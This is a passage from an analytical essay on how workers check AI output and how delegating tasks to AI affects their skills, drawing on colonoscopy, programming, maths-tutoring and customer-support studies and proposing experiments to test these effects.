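Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to wait for the AI's output or interact with it. Both measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the answer did. But a delay makes people wait for good outputs as well as bad ones. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 100 outputs takes 50 minutes, even if only two or three contain an error.

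The most demanding version requires workers to give their own answer first. This gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, but they have to do the task to get it. For task B, a full attempt takes 20 units of effort, so delegating no longer saves any. People may also stick to their first answer, as the freelancers in Almog's study often did even though the AI was far more accurate. So the measure is better suited to quick judgements on which people trust the AI too much, such as reading a scan, than to writing a report.

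An easier alternative would be to write down a few expectations before opening the draft. A doctor could list the three facts that a medical note must include, and an accountant could estimate the total. This might help most with omissions, which are hard to see in fluent text. The method would still need testing, and it only works for people who know the subject well enough to have expectations. Workers who lose skill through delegating may find it harder to form them.

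People can also focus their checking on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Shaw and Nave suggest showing users how confident the AI is in each answer, though they didn't test this. Suppose five of 100 outputs contain errors, and four of those are among the 20 in which the AI is least confident. If a check takes ten minutes and catches every error, checking those 20 takes 200 minutes and finds four errors, whereas checking all 100 takes 1,000 minutes and finds five. The time saved depends on the AI's confidence scores being accurate, as they were in Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiment. If the AI were confident in its wrong answers, people would check other outputs and miss the errors.

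### How to test whether dislike reduces checking

None of these studies reports whether people check the AI's work least on the tasks they most want to get rid of. Dell'Acqua came close by recording how long recruiters spent on each application and asking them after the experiment how much they had enjoyed the task, but he doesn't report how the two were related. Any relationship would be hard to interpret anyway, because the AI itself could have made the task more or less enjoyable.

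A test has to measure people's dislike of a task before they see the AI's work, and measure checking directly. The experiment with stale and fresh tasks proposed earlier could do both with a few additions. Before each round, participants say how much of their pay they would give up to have the AI do the task. The computer then decides at random whether each participant gets the AI, and those who do receive output with planted errors. The original documents open only when participants click on them, so the researchers can see who looked and for how long. They can also count how many of the planted errors each participant caught.

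If people who would pay the most to escape a task also check it least, that would support the link between eagerness and poor checking. It wouldn't show that dislike was the cause, because those people may also trust the AI more. The random choice of which task becomes stale helps with this, and so does telling half the participants the AI's true error rate. The explanations then predict different results:

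| Why people check too little | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| They dislike the work | They check the stale task less, even when they know the error rate |
| They overestimate the AI | They check more once they know the error rate |
| They have automation bias | They miss errors even when the correct figure is already on the screen |
| Errors cost them little | They check more when they have to put the errors right themselves |

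The imposed rounds without AI are still needed because half an hour on the stale task might change how well people can spot errors in it.

The main practical difficulty is that errors have to be rare to be realistic, so the study needs many participants. To detect a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught, the researchers would need roughly 400 planted errors in each group. If each participant checks 40 outputs and one in ten has an error, each group needs about 100 people. The actual number would be somewhat higher because some participants check more carefully than others. If only one output in 100 has an error, each group needs about 1,000 people. Researchers could plant more errors to save money, but participants would soon learn to expect them and check more than they would at work.

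## What happens to skills when tasks are handed over

People lose skills they stop using, so a worker who hands over the same task every week may get worse at checking the AI's version just as she comes to depend on that check.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". When machines do most of the work, the people who run them have to watch for faults and do the tasks that nobody could automate. They no longer practise their skills day to day, yet they have to step in on the rare occasions when it is crucial. Bainbridge argued that these operators therefore need more training than before.

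### Why it matters which tasks people give up

A worker who delegates the tasks that the AI does most reliably hands over A and C. She loses practice at both, but the AI gets them wrong only 3% of the time, so she will seldom have to step in. A worker who delegates the tasks she dislikes hands over A and B, and loses practice at B, which the AI gets wrong 30% of the time. Even if all these skills fade at the same speed, the second worker loses one she needs more.

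Tedious tasks can also exercise skills that are useful elsewhere. An accountant who matches invoices to payments by hand learns what each supplier usually charges, which may help her notice a wrong figure in a report. Suppose task A helps with task B in this way. In the earlier example, handing over A gains 17, and handing over B with a thorough check gains 4 because the worker catches and fixes four in five of the AI's errors. If she stops doing A and then catches only two in five, the success rate on B falls from 94% to 82%. If checking takes the same effort as before, handing over B now loses 8, which leaves her 12 worse off on each B. Giving up A is still worthwhile if she has one B for every A, but not if she has two, because she then loses 24 and gains only 17. If she thinks only about today's effort, she will give up A in both cases.

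Delegating dull tasks probably carries a different risk from delegating tiring ones. Workers can usually already do the dull tasks, so they risk losing a skill by handing them over. Tiring tasks are more often new to them, so they risk never learning the skill. *Ontological deskilling* (2026), a review of accounts of how doctors lose skills, says delegation takes away chances for repetition, correction and consolidation. Repetition makes tasks dull, and being corrected often makes them tiring.

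MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) advises employers to minimise drudgery and promote learning, but these aims conflict when people learn from the drudgery. Some workers do think ahead, such as the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who worked without an agent to practise a skill.

### Experienced doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the screen during the examination, and the clinics used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each done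 more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study has no comparison group of clinics that never got AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired or rushed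 the doctors. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test this.

The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before they had AI. AI should have raised that figure. Either something else made adenomas rarer or harder to find that winter, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI on.

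A comparison group would help separate these explanations. If detection at similar clinics without AI had fallen from 28% to 25% over the same months, only about half of the six-point drop would be due to AI. Advanced adenomas are more serious, and the number found per colonoscopy didn't change, but they are too rare for the study to rule out a modest fall.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter about the study. A doctor who expects the AI to spot growths may spend less time scanning each image and more time making sure the camera sees every part of the bowel, which may be sensible with the AI on but unsafe without it. In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers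 describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

### What later studies of doctors found

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm wide, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

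| Doctors | What they had to find | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after its removal) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after its removal) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy, because the three with the lowest initial rates did few in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

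This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than the number of colonoscopies suggests. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the final figure runs from about 23% to 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. AI also didn't help these doctors while they had it, and if they mostly ignored it, they had no reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but their last phase came about 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

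Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall in the three years after AI was introduced. The same problem of ordinary learning applies to this study.

Training with AI may even help doctors work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts taught the AI-trained doctors to look more carefully. But the doctors were not randomly assigned, and with three in each group, one or two talented people could account for the difference. The large number of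 patients, 6,000 in total, makes the estimate of each doctor's rate more precise but doesn't make up for having so few doctors.

There is even less evidence from other parts of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study that directly tested whether clinicians keep their skills.

### Programmers who finished the task without learning from it

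Unlike experienced doctors, who already have a skill to lose, beginners who delegate may never acquire one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to all of them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

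The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs for checking an AI's work. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see why the programmers without AI learned more. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for the programmers with AI. Many of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them meant learning the ideas that the quiz tested. Someone who delegates to escape frustration also misses what they would have learned from fixing errors.

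The recordings also showed six ways of using the assistant, with very different results.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
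| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who worked without AI, or more. But the groups were tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Someone who already understands this kind of programming may find it easier to ask good conceptual questions, and would also do better on the quiz. To find out whether the questions themselves help, researchers would have to assign people to ask them.

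The ways of working that preserved learning also saved hardly any time. People without AI took about 23 minutes. Those who had the AI write everything finished three and a half minutes sooner but scored 28 points lower on the quiz. They were right to delegate if they never use the Trio library again. But if they later lose more than three and a half minutes because they understand it less well, for example while looking for an error in the AI's code, they would have done better to learn it.

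Participants took the quiz straight after the task, so the experiment can't show how long the difference lasts. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says that most of them were junior engineers. They knew about the quiz in advance, but they earned $150 whatever they scored, and Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could. People who needed Trio for their jobs might have tried harder to understand it. But a current agent that writes and tests the whole program would leave them even less to do.

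### Students who practised with AI

A larger experiment found a similar gap between performance and learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to guide students towards the answer without giving it away. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

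According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper on the experiment, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had never had AI. These percentages are relative, so if the textbook group had scored 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam.

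The researchers conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm, and its users' practice scores more than doubled. But Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that they did no better on the exam than students without AI. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have overestimated what these students could do alone, and an employer who judges a trainee by work she does with AI could make the same mistake.

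This is stronger evidence than the programming experiment because the researchers randomly varied how the AI helped. It is less direct evidence about work, because a maths exercise is useful only for what the student learns, while an employer can use a finished report even if its author learned nothing.

People can also learn from AI-written help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got maths help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Students may skip the explanation when they can have the answer, so the GPT Base result doesn't mean that AI explanations are bad for learning.

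### When workers learn from the AI

The strongest evidence that workers can gain skill from AI comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at one firm as it introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. Agents who had the AI from their first day performed as well after two months as others did after eight to ten months.

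The AI sometimes went down unexpectedly. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of the research, reports that during these outages, agents who had been using the AI still outperformed those who had never had it. The lasting gains were larger for agents who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. These agents may also have been the most eager to learn, and an outage is a much less careful test than an exam. But if the AI had made agents dependent on it, they should have done worse than their colleagues during the outages.

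Agents may have learned because they stayed involved. They followed only about 38% of the AI's suggestions, so they still decided what to send and then saw how customers reacted. Tsipursky suggests that this feedback explains why the agents learned and the students using GPT Base didn't. That is a reasonable guess, but the two studies differ in many other ways. The AI had also learned from the firm's best agents, so it showed beginners how an expert would reply. The best agents had little to learn from it, and they became no more productive while the quality of their work fell slightly.

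So the customer support result may not apply to a worker who hands over a whole task. Someone who receives a finished expense report has an example of good work, but she can learn from it only if she reads it. If she delegated it because she can't stand expense reports, she is unlikely to study how the AI did it.

### Skills that no longer matter

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), and most drivers seem happy with that. The same article describes a group of accountants who had relied on automated software, which wasn't AI, for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, which nobody would have noticed if they had kept the software.

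Whether a skill still matters depends partly on whether the worker may have to do the task without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots, which differ in this respect. A person whose calculator breaks can usually wait for another one, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the plane. In their reply, the Polish researchers note that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

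It also matters whether the skill supports something else, such as checking. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026) lists documentation, billing and scheduling among the repetitive tasks that AI could take over from doctors, and warns that young doctors may never acquire clinical skills if they rely on AI too much. Scheduling seems safe to give up. Documentation is less clear, because a trainee who writes up a patient gets practice in diagnosis by deciding which symptoms matter. An experienced doctor has already had plenty of this practice, so writing the note may be worthwhile only for the trainee.

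Workers have to guess how long a skill will stay useful, and rapid progress in AI makes this harder. If the AI's success rate on B rises from 70% to 99%, the ability to catch its errors becomes much less valuable. But the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot, as Bainbridge pointed out about rare interventions. When the stakes are high and the skill takes years to build, it seems wise to keep it until the AI has a long record on the task. A skill that someone could relearn in a week isn't worth protecting.

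### Ways to keep a skill

Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

The most common proposal is to work without AI some of the time. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of "AI-off" practice, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without AI. For task A, this could mean giving up only a small part of the gain from delegating. If doing one A in ten by hand is enough to keep the skill, the worker gives up a gain of 17 on that one, or an average of 1.7 per task. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, and the answer probably differs between spotting a growth on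 a screen and drafting a contract. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if they did lose skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it.

This remedy is harder to follow when workers dislike the tasks they need to practise. A worker who chooses which tasks to do by hand will probably choose the ones she enjoys, so she will practise C when she needs more practice at B. A manager or a simple rota could assign the tasks instead, giving priority to those where the AI fails most often or where an error would do the most harm.

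A second approach is to keep using AI but ask it to teach. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest asking for explanations, or asking about concepts and then writing the code oneself. They note that some AI products now have learning modes for this purpose. The best test of the idea so far is GPT Tutor, which prevented a loss without producing a clear gain. These methods also take away part of what the worker wanted from delegating. Somebody who hands over a report to avoid thinking about it won't welcome questions about how she would structure it, and may turn the learning mode off.

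### What researchers would need to track

None of these studies followed workers who chose which tasks to delegate and later tested their skill at those tasks. The Polish clinics decided when doctors had AI, and Shen and Tamkin assigned everyone the same two programs. Records of AI use show what people hand over, but not what they can still do alone.

Testing workers once, after they have delegated for a year, wouldn't be enough to tell whether delegating had weakened their skills. Suppose a worker gets 60% of one kind of task right and 90% of another, and hands over the first kind because she is bad at it. If her skills didn't change, a test a year later would still find her 30 points worse at the task she delegates, which would look like a large loss of skill.

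A better study would start before the workers get AI. Researchers would test them on each of their regular tasks and ask how much they dislike each one, how reliable they expect the AI to be, and which tasks they want to hand over. The researchers would then randomly pick some of the tasks each worker wants to hand over, and the worker would keep doing those by hand. After six months and again after a year, everyone would do all the tasks without AI and look for planted errors in AI versions of them. The difference in scores between the tasks they gave up and the ones they had to keep would measure how much skill they lost by delegating.

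The study could also distinguish between kinds of loss. Experienced workers who get worse have lost a skill. Beginners have failed to learn one if they improve less than beginners who still work by hand. If a few days of practice restores the experienced workers' scores, they had mostly changed their habits. Researchers would record how often each worker had to do the task alone or correct the AI's version during the year, to judge whether the skill still matters.

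If workers who choose what to delegate by what they dislike lose more of the skills they later need, the loss should be concentrated in tasks like B, which they dislike and the AI often gets wrong. The hardest part of testing this would be keeping the AI the same throughout. Models change so quickly that the AI might become reliable at B before the final test, and the workers would then have lost a skill they no longer needed.
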